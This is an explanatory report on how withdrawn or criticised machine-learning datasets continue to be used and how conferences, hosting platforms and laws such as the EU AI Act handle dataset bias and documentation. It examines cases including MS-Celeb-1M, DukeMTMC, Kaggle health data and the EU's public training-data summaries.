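Peng and colleagues examined whether researchers then stopped using the data. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of news photographs that stayed available. In December 2020 they used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to find papers that cited any of the three datasets or their better-known derivatives. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, spread across the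 years of publication. Peng then recorded which dataset or derivative each of the 946 different papers in the sample had used.

Papers published in 2020 still used both withdrawn datasets, mostly through derivatives:

| Source of the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model already trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total uses in the sample | 54 | 73 |

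Because the sample held a fifth of the papers, dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate for all of them:

MS-Celeb-1M: 54 / 0.2 = 270 uses

DukeMTMC: 73 / 0.2 = 365 uses

That is about 635 uses in one year. Sampling error could move either total by roughly a quarter. Both may also be too low. When the team repeated its search in August 2021, it found that the first search had missed about 8% of the 2020 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 3% for DukeMTMC. If the missing papers used the data equally often, the totals would rise to about 293 and 376. Papers that relied on derivatives the team didn't know about would raise them further.

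Most of the DukeMTMC uses were of a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of images of pedestrians cropped from the original video. Researchers use it to test whether software can recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020, and it was still available for download even though the Duke researchers had removed the original video. Across all years, the sample contained only 14 uses of the original video, compared with 142 of DukeMTMC-ReID.

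MS-Celeb-1M remained available after Microsoft removed it. According to Luccioni and colleagues, somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, less than two months later. Peng and colleagues found five derivative datasets that still contained its images and 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on it.

Users would have had trouble finding an explanation for the withdrawals. Neither dataset's creators asked people to stop using it. The Duke researchers apologised in a student newspaper, but the dataset's website disappeared, along with its licence. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people trying to find one of the two datasets after the withdrawals. One, a student writing a thesis on recognising pedestrians, said that all the relevant papers used DukeMTMC. In two of the posts, people mentioned the privacy investigations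 but still asked where to get the data.

These figures are strong evidence that withdrawal did not end the use of either dataset, but much weaker evidence about whether it reduced use. Some of the 2020 papers must have reported work that began before April 2019, and others were probably already under review. Research on recognising faces and pedestrians was also growing, so use might have been higher if the datasets had not been withdrawn.

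The derivatives also matter for bias. Of the 41 that Peng and colleagues identified across the three datasets, seven added new labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Five of the 41 were "cleaned" versions of MS-Celeb-1M, from which people had tried to remove wrongly labelled pictures. Peng and colleagues ask whether such cleaning removes more pictures of some groups than of others. If it does, a derivative could be less balanced than the original, and an audit of the original would not reveal this.

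### Licence terms on trained models

Trained models kept the original licence terms less often than derived datasets did. All four of the available DukeMTMC derivatives that Peng and colleagues checked kept the ban on commercial use, as did four of the seven MS-Celeb-1M derivatives. But only three of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept the ban. Nine had standard software licences that allow commercial use, and the other nine had no licence.

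Peng and colleagues go too far in describing all 18 repositories without the ban as having commercial licences, because nine had no licence, and publishing a model without one does not give anyone permission to sell it. However, a developer who found one of these nine would not have seen Microsoft's terms either. Microsoft's original licence prohibited distributing any derivatives, so even the three repositories that kept the ban may have broken it if a trained model counts as a derivative.

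ImageNet has similar terms and had similar results. Only three of 12 repositories with models trained on it restricted commercial use. The software libraries Keras and PyTorch also come with such models, so a company can load one with a line or two of code. A company that trained its own model on ImageNet for a product would fairly clearly break the licence. Downloading a trained model has almost the same practical effect, but its legal status is uncertain.

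Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which people asked whether a dataset's licence applies to models trained on it. One person replied that everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of Keras thought that trained models generally have their own licence and don't inherit the data's. A representative of PyTorch said there was no official answer. The researchers acknowledge that these are anecdotes, and they don't show how many companies sell products based on such models. But they suggest that dataset maintainers who want to restrict trained models need to say so explicitly.

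A later search seemed to show that use of MS-Celeb-1M had fallen sharply. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four projects using it on 10 December 2022, compared this with the 21 repositories in the earlier study, and concluded that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets was falling.

The comparison is unsound because the two teams searched differently. Peng and colleagues started with six kinds of face-recognition model that developers commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M. They followed links from the papers and searched GitHub for each model's name. The later team searched for the dataset's name, first on GitHub and then through Google. The first search would find a repository called "InsightFace_TF", but the second could easily miss it, even if its model was trained entirely on MS-Celeb-1M.

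Peng and colleagues published the addresses of all 21 repositories, so a sound comparison would have been easy. Someone could revisit them and count how many still offer the models, although this would miss any new repositories.

In the later study, six of the 116 GitHub projects that named their datasets, or about 5%, used one that its makers had withdrawn. The team chose popular projects and could check only those that named their data, so the share among all projects could be quite different.

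### Advertising with Labeled Faces in the Wild

Labeled Faces in the Wild is the closest case in this study to a response to bias. Its maintainers released it in 2007 without a licence, so users had no conditions to break. In 2019 they added a disclaimer to its website that describes the lack of diversity among the people pictured and says nobody should use the data "to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose".

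By then, companies were using the dataset heavily. In 2010 the best software correctly judged whether two of the dataset's photographs showed the same person only 84.5% of the time. As accuracy approached 100%, developers began to use the test to promote products. Peng and colleagues examined old versions of the dataset's website, where people could submit results. Only three of the 38 results from before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016.

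The team also found four companies that advertised their results on the dataset. One, Innovative Technology, described its system as 99.88% accurate and gave Labeled Faces in the Wild as the source of that figure.

As in *Gender Shades*, a high overall score can hide a large difference between groups. About 1.57% of the people in the collection appear to be 20 or under. Suppose they account for the same share of the test and that all the system's mistakes involve them. Their error rate would be:

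0.12% / 1.57% ≈ 7.6%

This is more than 60 times the overall rate. Nothing suggests that Innovative Technology's system was this uneven, but a customer could not rule it out from the advertised figure.

The advertisements show that the disclaimer did not stop every company from using the dataset in this way, but they are not good evidence that companies ignored it. Peng and colleagues don't know whether the maintainers meant to discourage advertising. They also don't report when each company first published its claim, so some claims may be older than the disclaimer. The count would exclude any company that removed its advertisement in response to it.

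### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Nobody withdrew the three standard fairness datasets, so they are a better test of how researchers respond to criticism about bias. The corrected documentation for German Credit appeared in 2019, and the main critiques of Adult and COMPAS appeared in 2021.

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies, mostly from software engineering. Adult appeared in 48 of them (51%), German Credit in 37 (39%) and COMPAS in 30 (32%). No other dataset appeared in more than 27. Some studies used more than one dataset, so the counts overlap.

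These totals do not show what researchers did after the critiques, because the studies go back to about 2017 and the table of datasets combines all the years. A 2018 study that used Adult, for example, could not have responded to a 2021 paper. The percentages are also not directly comparable with those from the survey by Fabris and colleagues, which covered a much broader range of research.

Some researchers kept using these datasets, including Ceccon and colleagues in 2025 and Dong and colleagues in 2026. But a few examples aren't enough to establish a trend. That would require yearly usage counts for each dataset, and none seem to be available.

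Much of the work for such a count is already done. Nepomuceno and Petrillo published a list of their 95 studies, and Simson and colleagues published their notes on the datasets used in fairness papers. Adding the year of each paper would show how the share of papers using each dataset changed. The share matters more than the number because the field has grown quickly. Suppose that 10 of 20 fairness papers used Adult in 2020, and 40 of 160 did in 2025. The number using it would have quadrupled, but the share would have fallen from 50% to 25%.

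Few of the studies in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping appear to have adopted the census data that Ding and colleagues released in 2021 to replace Adult. The mapping's table lists nine datasets, the least common of which appeared in only five studies, and the replacement is not among them. Nepomuceno and Petrillo may have counted some uses of the new data under Adult, since both concern income and come from US government surveys.

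### Dubious health data on Kaggle

A recent dispute over health data shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get a hosting platform to act. The critics doubted that the data came from real patients, which is a different problem from bias.

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They assessed the datasets against nine items from a standard checklist for reporting medical prediction models, such as where, when and how the data were collected. According to a statement from the team's university, QUT (2026), both datasets scored zero out of nine. They also contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records.

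Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from one or both datasets. They found evidence that doctors had used three of the models, and one was cited in a patent for a medical device. The studies also appeared in 86 review articles. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, compared this to laundering because few readers of a review check the original data.

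The researchers wanted Kaggle to remove both datasets. Kaggle replied that the datasets did not break its terms of service. It considered artificial data legitimate for testing software but not as evidence for medical decisions, and said it was working on ways to make such data easier to recognise.

Barnett had more success with a third dataset, of photographs supposedly showing people who had had a stroke. Many of them had Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes the face droop, and others were celebrities. Barnett complained to Kaggle, to no effect, that the dataset was scientific nonsense. Barnett then traced four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright. By July 2026 Kaggle had removed the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke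 dataset for copyright infringement*.

As with Books3, the copyright owner could force a removal when other critics could not. An auditor who finds bias in a collection of photographs could also try to have it removed through a copyright complaint, but only if someone who owned some of the pictures were willing to complain. The removal would also not tell users what was wrong with the data. The Kaggle page now shows only an error message, so someone who already has the photographs would not learn from it that the diagnoses were wrong.

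The stroke dataset that Gibson and colleagues had examined stayed online, and researchers kept using it. In early July 2026, one group defended its choice in a new paper by pointing out that more than 100 research articles had used the same data. The group took this figure from Barnett's team, which had counted the articles to show how far the problem had spread. Another researcher had earlier defended one of the datasets by citing 25 articles that used it. A dataset can therefore seem trustworthy because it is popular, and even a critical audit can add to its reputation if readers take only the article count from it.

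Journals did more than Kaggle about the published studies, but they acted slowly. By 10 July, they had retracted seven of the 125 articles, and other investigations were still under way.

### Retracted papers in AI training text

The system for announcing retractions of journal articles is far more developed than any for datasets. Publishers post notices, and a public database collects them. Even so, a retracted article can remain in the text used to train language models.

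Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and found about 12,200, nearly a third. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A developer who trained a model on peS2o would therefore be using thousands of retracted papers with no indication that they had been retracted.

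The most common reasons for retraction included errors, unreliable results and fake peer review, so this is not a measure of bias. Gracia also relied on a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to read and classify most of the material. In the first check of the method for matching papers, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which was below the standard Gracia had set in advance. In a larger check, 145 of 150 were correct, and the estimate of 12,200 accounts for the remaining errors. Gracia's company develops the measurement tool used in the study, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

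People also continue to cite retracted papers. In a separate random sample of 397, Gracia found that 212 (53%) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, and some citations may have been critical. OpenAlex, the catalogue that supplied the citation records, had correctly marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so the information was available, but many authors either didn't look for it or cited the paper anyway.

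Another of Gracia's tests suggests that keeping the notice next to the text helps. Gracia showed five language models two versions of each of 59 passages from EU laws, the original and an official correction, and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels were in the question, so the test doesn't show what would happen if developers added them to training data.

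### A standard procedure for withdrawing datasets

Luccioni and colleagues propose that dataset makers follow a standard procedure when they withdraw a dataset, instead of letting a web page disappear. It begins with a deprecation report, which has six parts:

- The reasons explain what is wrong with the dataset, whom it could harm and what effects its removal may have.
- The execution plan covers how the makers will stop access, tell users and deal with derivatives.
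- The appeal mechanism lets users object or ask for more time.
- The timeline gives people notice, with less of it if the data are doing serious harm.
- The post-deprecation protocol sets out who may still see a sealed copy, and for what purpose.
- The publication check asks authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn data without permission.

FaceFeels, an imaginary collection of six million faces for training software to recognise emotions, illustrates the report. Its makers had asked people to apply for the data with a university email address, so they have a list of users and write to all of them. They also find a copy on another website and ask its administrators to replace it with a notice within 30 days. Users have 30 days to appeal. Afterwards, the makers keep one copy for researchers who want to study the collection's effects on existing systems, but not for training new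 ones.

The second part of the proposal is a permanent identifier for each dataset, such as the DOI that most journal articles have. A DOI links to a record that the dataset's makers can update, so readers can still find an explanation after the files are gone. Few datasets have one. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found DOIs for only about 3% of computer-vision datasets, and Peng and colleagues found none among the 38 datasets they examined.

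The third part is a central public list of withdrawn datasets, which a major conference or professional body would run. Outsiders could also report faults there, so an auditor who found bias could post a warning even if the dataset's makers had lost interest or could not be found.

Addressing derivatives would probably make the most difference. If the Duke researchers had named DukeMTMC-ReID in a public report and persuaded its maintainers to remove it, they would have dealt with the source of 63 of the 73 uses in the 2020 sample. A notice about only the original dataset would have concerned just one of those uses. Peng and colleagues suggest that dataset makers also set rules for derivatives from the start, for example by requiring permission for any type they have not approved in advance. Several dataset makers told them that such duties could discourage people from creating datasets, which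 already brings little professional reward.

Retracted journal articles already have permanent identifiers, notices and a central database, yet more than half of those in Gracia's sample were still cited. This is a reason for caution about the list of withdrawn datasets, which would help people who want to check but would do little to stop others from using the data. The publication check is meant to reach people who wouldn't consult the list, by making authors answer a question before their paper could appear.

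Legal worries could also make the reports less informative. Luccioni and colleagues accept that dataset makers may have to leave out some of their reasons for a withdrawal to avoid admitting liability. This is more likely to affect withdrawals over privacy or copyright than those over bias, but a dataset often has several faults, and its makers might give the safest reason and not mention the bias.

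### What usage counts leave out

Better records would make uses easier to count, but even careful counts miss some. Of the 142 papers in the sample that used DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative of DukeMTMC, 63 (44%) cited only the paper that introduced the derivative, so a search for citations of the original would have missed them. Searching by name is also unreliable, because some authors wrote "DukeMTMC" when they had evidently used the derivative. Peng and colleagues could not determine exactly which dataset another 42 papers had used, or whether they had used one at all.

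Counts of papers also leave out most commercial use. A company that builds a product on a model trained on withdrawn data has no reason to publish a paper about it. Luccioni and colleagues point out that such systems leave no citations for outsiders to follow. If academics stopped using a dataset while companies continued, the withdrawal would look successful in a count of papers.

Counting the papers that use a biased dataset also doesn't show whether they use it well. One researcher might train a hiring model on Adult and report a single accuracy score. Another might use Adult to show how the income threshold distorts such scores. A third might report results on Adult for comparison with older work but base the conclusions on newer data. All three papers would count equally, although only the first disregards the auditors' advice.

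A more informative study would take a random sample of papers from several years before and after a critique and record whether each one mentioned the fault, corrected for it, added a second dataset or limited its conclusions. It would date each paper by its first submission and leave out the first year after the critique, when many projects would already have been under way. Two people would classify each paper without seeing its date, so that their expectations about progress could not influence the results. If the share of papers that took the fault into account rose from 10% to 40%, the critique might well have improved research practice, even if just as many papers used the dataset as before.

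## What conferences, hosting platforms and laws require

In the earlier cases, most of the people who wrote warnings, followed them or withdrew datasets did so voluntarily. Conferences and governments now require some of these steps. A few of their rules require someone to publish a warning and a few require someone to act on a fault, but several that sound relevant to bias do neither.

### Compulsory warnings at NeurIPS

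NeurIPS requires authors of new datasets to describe them in Croissant, the standard machine-readable format. A Croissant file has core fields, such as the dataset's name, licence and list of files. It can also have "responsible AI" fields, which cover biases, limitations and social impact.

In 2025 NeurIPS made the core fields compulsory for its datasets track but left the responsible-AI fields optional. This is a rough test of whether compulsion works, because the same authors faced both. NeurIPS reported that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked a licence, 4.9% lacked a description and fewer than 1% lacked a name. Few submissions included the optional fields. The comparison suggests that compulsion works but exaggerates its effect, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms generate the core fields automatically, while authors have to write about biases themselves. *A Systematic Review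 of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of the track's datasets were often unclear, even though the field already had milder measures such as checklists and ethics reviews.

In May 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track also made a minimum set of responsible-AI fields compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) argued in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that standard information about a dataset's limits and intended use would reduce misuse and biased results. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, the biases field covers known or suspected biases, the groups that may be over- or under-represented, and the possible effect on a model. The limitations field includes any uses the authors explicitly advise against, which download pages rarely list. Together, the two fields cover most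 of what a usable warning needs, but authors don't have to say how large the problem is.

Authors first run their file through a validator, which, according to NeurIPS, checks that the required fields are present and that software can load the data. The organisers then reject submissions that clearly lack a valid file. For the rest, NeurIPS gives reviewers an automated report and tells them to judge whether the authors have adequately described biases and limitations. Authors can correct small gaps during the review, but empty or placeholder text can lead to immediate rejection. The validator would accept a sentence such as "the data may reflect social biases", so only an attentive reviewer could flag it as inadequate.

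In the 2025 survey, 11% of the reviewers who replied had relied on the papers without looking at the datasets directly. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and careful reviewers may have been more likely to reply.

NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions on 24 September, and no figures on the quality of the new fields appear to be available yet. A good test would be to count how many accepted papers from 2025 and from 2026 name an affected group, give a number and identify a use to avoid.

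Even a good answer may not reach the dataset's users. Authors upload the completed Croissant file to OpenReview, the peer-review website, but the guidelines do not require them to add the same information to the dataset's download page. The platforms fill in only the core fields, so someone who downloads a Croissant file from Hugging Face could get a version without the warning. The rule helps more with derived datasets, because authors who build on an existing dataset must give its web address and describe what they changed. A user could follow that link to the source's own warning, if it has one.

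The rule also covers only a small share of datasets. The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, while people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face, according to Arda and colleagues. A year of submissions therefore equals about two days of uploads, although conference datasets are probably more influential than most.

### Conference rules on withdrawn datasets

The NeurIPS metadata rule requires authors to publish a warning but does not require later users to heed it. Other conference rules do apply to users, mostly when a dataset's makers have withdrawn it.

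CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, added advice on withdrawn datasets to its reviewer guidelines in November 2021 (CVPR, 2021). In the 2026 guidelines, CVPR tells reviewers that using a withdrawn dataset is "not in itself grounds for rejection" but deserves very close scrutiny. Reviewers must flag the paper to the organisers and consider whether the authors had a convincing reason to use the dataset and no alternative. If the paper is good enough without the experiments that use the dataset, reviewers can advise the authors to remove them.

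CVPR also forbids reviewers to demand a comparison on a withdrawn dataset. This removes one of the pressures that, according to Bao and colleagues, keep flawed benchmarks in use. In *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, Kellenberger recommends leaving such a dataset out and explaining that this may prevent some comparisons with earlier work.

ECCV, another major computer-vision conference, gives its reviewers the same advice. Its ethics guidelines are stricter about one dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, which ECCV states "should not be used in ECCV submissions". Most later uses of Duke's surveillance footage were of this derivative, so naming it matters much more than naming the original video. The two documents conflict, because an author who reads the ethics guidelines will think the dataset is banned, while a reviewer who follows the reviewer advice may accept a good reason for using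 it.

The NeurIPS code of ethics has the broadest ban, under which authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. NeurIPS keeps a list of such datasets, much as Luccioni and colleagues proposed, and can reject papers that violate the code.

These rules would rarely affect a dataset whose main fault is bias, because makers seldom withdraw datasets for that reason. The rules cover Tiny Images, whose makers withdrew it, but not Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, which nobody has withdrawn. They also would not cover Boston Housing, which scikit-learn removed, because scikit-learn's developers had only distributed a copy.

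Under another part of the NeurIPS code, authors should assess how well their chosen dataset represents the intended population and report what they find. This comes closer to making users heed a warning, since an author who used Labeled Faces in the Wild would have to mention its shortage of women and children. CVPR only encourages authors to discuss limitations and social harm, and tells reviewers not to reject a paper solely for lacking this discussion.

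None of the three conferences appears to have published how many papers its reviewers flagged for using a withdrawn dataset. Peng and colleagues counted uses only up to 2020, before CVPR introduced its rule. Someone could extend their count to later CVPR papers and compare the trend with the one at conferences that have no rule.

### Hugging Face and Kaggle

Hosting platforms could enforce documentation more widely than any conference. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse together hosted the data for more than 80% of the papers NeurIPS accepted to its datasets track in 2025. But an uploader to Hugging Face can evidently leave out the dataset card, as many do, and can also upload a model without documentation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) found in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* that 753,881 of the platform's 2,305,649 models, or 33%,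 had no description file in December 2025. Kaggle rewards documentation with a higher usability score.

On Hugging Face, an uploader can gate a dataset so that people must log in and accept conditions before downloading it. An outside auditor who finds bias cannot impose gating, because the decision is the uploader's. Conference rules tend to discourage it. NeurIPS allows gating only in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, and recommends open licences. In 2025 most authors who stated a licence chose CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit, or CC0, which has no conditions. Neither lets a dataset's makers forbid a harmful use. Openness makes datasets easier to audit, but it leaves a warning as the main protection against misuse.

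Removal depends on the platform's terms of service. In the dispute over stroke data, Kaggle acted on a copyright complaint but not on scientific ones. If it treats bias complaints the same way, it will not remove a dataset because of an auditor's findings alone.

### The EU's duty to act on bias

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to act on biased data. Article 10 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and lending. These companies must examine their training data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and correct them.

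This duty applies to the company that provides the finished system, not to the maintainer of a dataset it used. It applies whether or not anyone has published a warning, but a specific warning would make it harder for the company to argue that it could not have found the fault.

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

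Many systems sold before those dates will be exempt for longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 must comply only if their providers substantially modify them later. Suppose two companies train hiring tools on the same records, which include very few women over 50. A company that starts selling its tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged version without meeting Article 10, while one that starts in January 2028 must examine the data first. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 even if they are older.

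The new regulation also made it easier to look for bias. To compare a model's errors by ethnicity or health, a company needs sensitive personal data, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to other AI providers and to organisations that use AI systems. They must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough, and delete the sensitive data promptly afterwards. Orrick notes that the change creates no obligation to look for bias. It is also written for providers and users of AI systems, so it may not help an academic who wants to audit someone else's dataset.

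The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to describe in technical documentation where their training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, but this duty has been delayed along with Article 10. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, including their methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. Regulators can ask to see this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it, so it cannot serve as a warning to the public.

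### Public summaries of training data

Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe its three sections in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The first covers the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists sources, including public datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers the removal of illegal content and compliance with copyright holders' opt-outs. No section covers bias, so a developer could complete the form without warning of prejudiced labels or missing groups.

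The summaries are still the best available evidence on how companies respond to a legal duty to document training data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched thoroughly in January 2026 and found only five public summaries, none from a major developer. Their research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by early December (*GPAI Training Transparency*). Companies released more models during the year, which explains some of the increase, but the jump around the enforcement date suggests that the prospect of fines did more to prompt publication than the duty alone.

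Compliance is still incomplete. The lab thought 20 models lacked a required summary in August and 46 in December. If each summary covered one model, 66% of the models that needed one would have had it in August and 63% in December. The true shares are uncertain because some summaries cover several models and the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary. In August the lab also planned to be stricter about counting related models separately, which could have lengthened the list.

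The lab grades each summary from A+ to F. The grade for transparency reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The grade for usefulness reflects whether people can find and understand it. By December it had graded 64 summaries:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The highest grades went mostly to smaller developers, including Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab designed the grading system itself, and another group might have been more lenient. But the choice of criteria alone is unlikely to explain large differences between companies that filled in the same form.

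The form may require too little detail. In its analysis *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the policy organisation Open Future objects that the form accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and make-up of the data. A developer can report roughly how much text it used without revealing how little of that text was in a particular dialect.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the types and approximate amount of data, any copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned the data. The required information does not include bias, so a summary can comply without a warning, and the law does not require anyone to act on what the summary contains. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to disclose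 trade secrets.

### A voluntary standard from NIST

In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a "zero draft", or early proposal, for a voluntary standard on documenting datasets and models, with a template for each. NIST aims to develop the draft into an international standard. It does not require anyone to publish a warning or follow one, although a customer or regulator could later make compliance a condition of doing business.

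Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on AI, summarises a discussion between its member companies and NIST in *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026). It recommends a common template with "profiles" for individual industries, so that a hospital and a bank could each interpret the same field to suit its work. It also calls for plain language and worked examples, because documentation that only specialists can understand makes transparency "performative".

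Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose keeping the NIST templates current by comparing them with millions of descriptions on Hugging Face. This would help the standard keep up with technical changes. But they treat common practice as best practice, and most dataset cards on Hugging Face leave bias out, so a revised template could lose its questions about bias. People are least likely to answer those questions unless a standard requires it.

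### Boilerplate or evidence

The main objection to compulsory documentation is that it produces boilerplate, standard wording that satisfies a rule without informing anyone. An author or company that has to fill in a field wants to do so quickly and without legal risk, and a vague sentence achieves both.

The EU summaries contain plenty of vague wording. The AI Accountability Lab's August review quotes Microsoft as saying that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, which doesn't reveal whether it did. Many developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so an auditor cannot repeat the kind of check that Dodge and colleagues ran on C4. They could measure what C4's filters had removed partly because they knew it came from the April 2019 copy. The lab concluded that most companies were trying to "box-tick" their way out of real compliance.

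Supporters of compulsory documentation reply that it creates a record that intermediaries can use, even if ordinary users never read it. An auditor can compare a company's statements with its model's behaviour, and a court can use those statements to establish what the company knew.

So far the record has been of little use in court. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train its Claude models, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which websites the company had scraped. None of the summaries the lab had read by August mentioned any of the data sources involved in lawsuits over AI training. The record has been more useful to auditors. Because the law has required summaries since August 2025, the lab could publish a list of models that apparently lack one, and the AI Office is now investigating compliance.

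Both sides are therefore partly right. Their conflict is hard to avoid because the more useful a statement would be as evidence, the more reason a company's lawyers have to make it vague. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring checkable facts, such as "women speak in 12% of the recordings", instead of statements nobody can disprove, such as "some groups may be under-represented". If the NeurIPS form required either a figure for each relevant group or the words "not measured", reviewers could spot an evasive answer without being experts on the data.

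Bender and Friedman also feared that compulsory documentation would discourage people from creating datasets. Early figures from NeurIPS are reassuring. Submissions to the datasets track rose from 1,820 in 2024 to 1,995 in 2025, when Croissant files became compulsory, and 82% of the 851 authors who answered the survey said hosting their data went smoothly. However, the survey did not cover anyone who had given up before submitting, and it took place before authors had to write about bias. It also doesn't show whether the rule was harder on researchers in poorer countries, who were Bender and Friedman's main concern.

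Compulsory warnings could become more valuable once Article 10 applies. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on a dataset whose Croissant file lists the share of women over 50 as 2%. From December 2027, a regulator could ask what the company did about that figure, and it would not be enough for the company to say it had not read the file.
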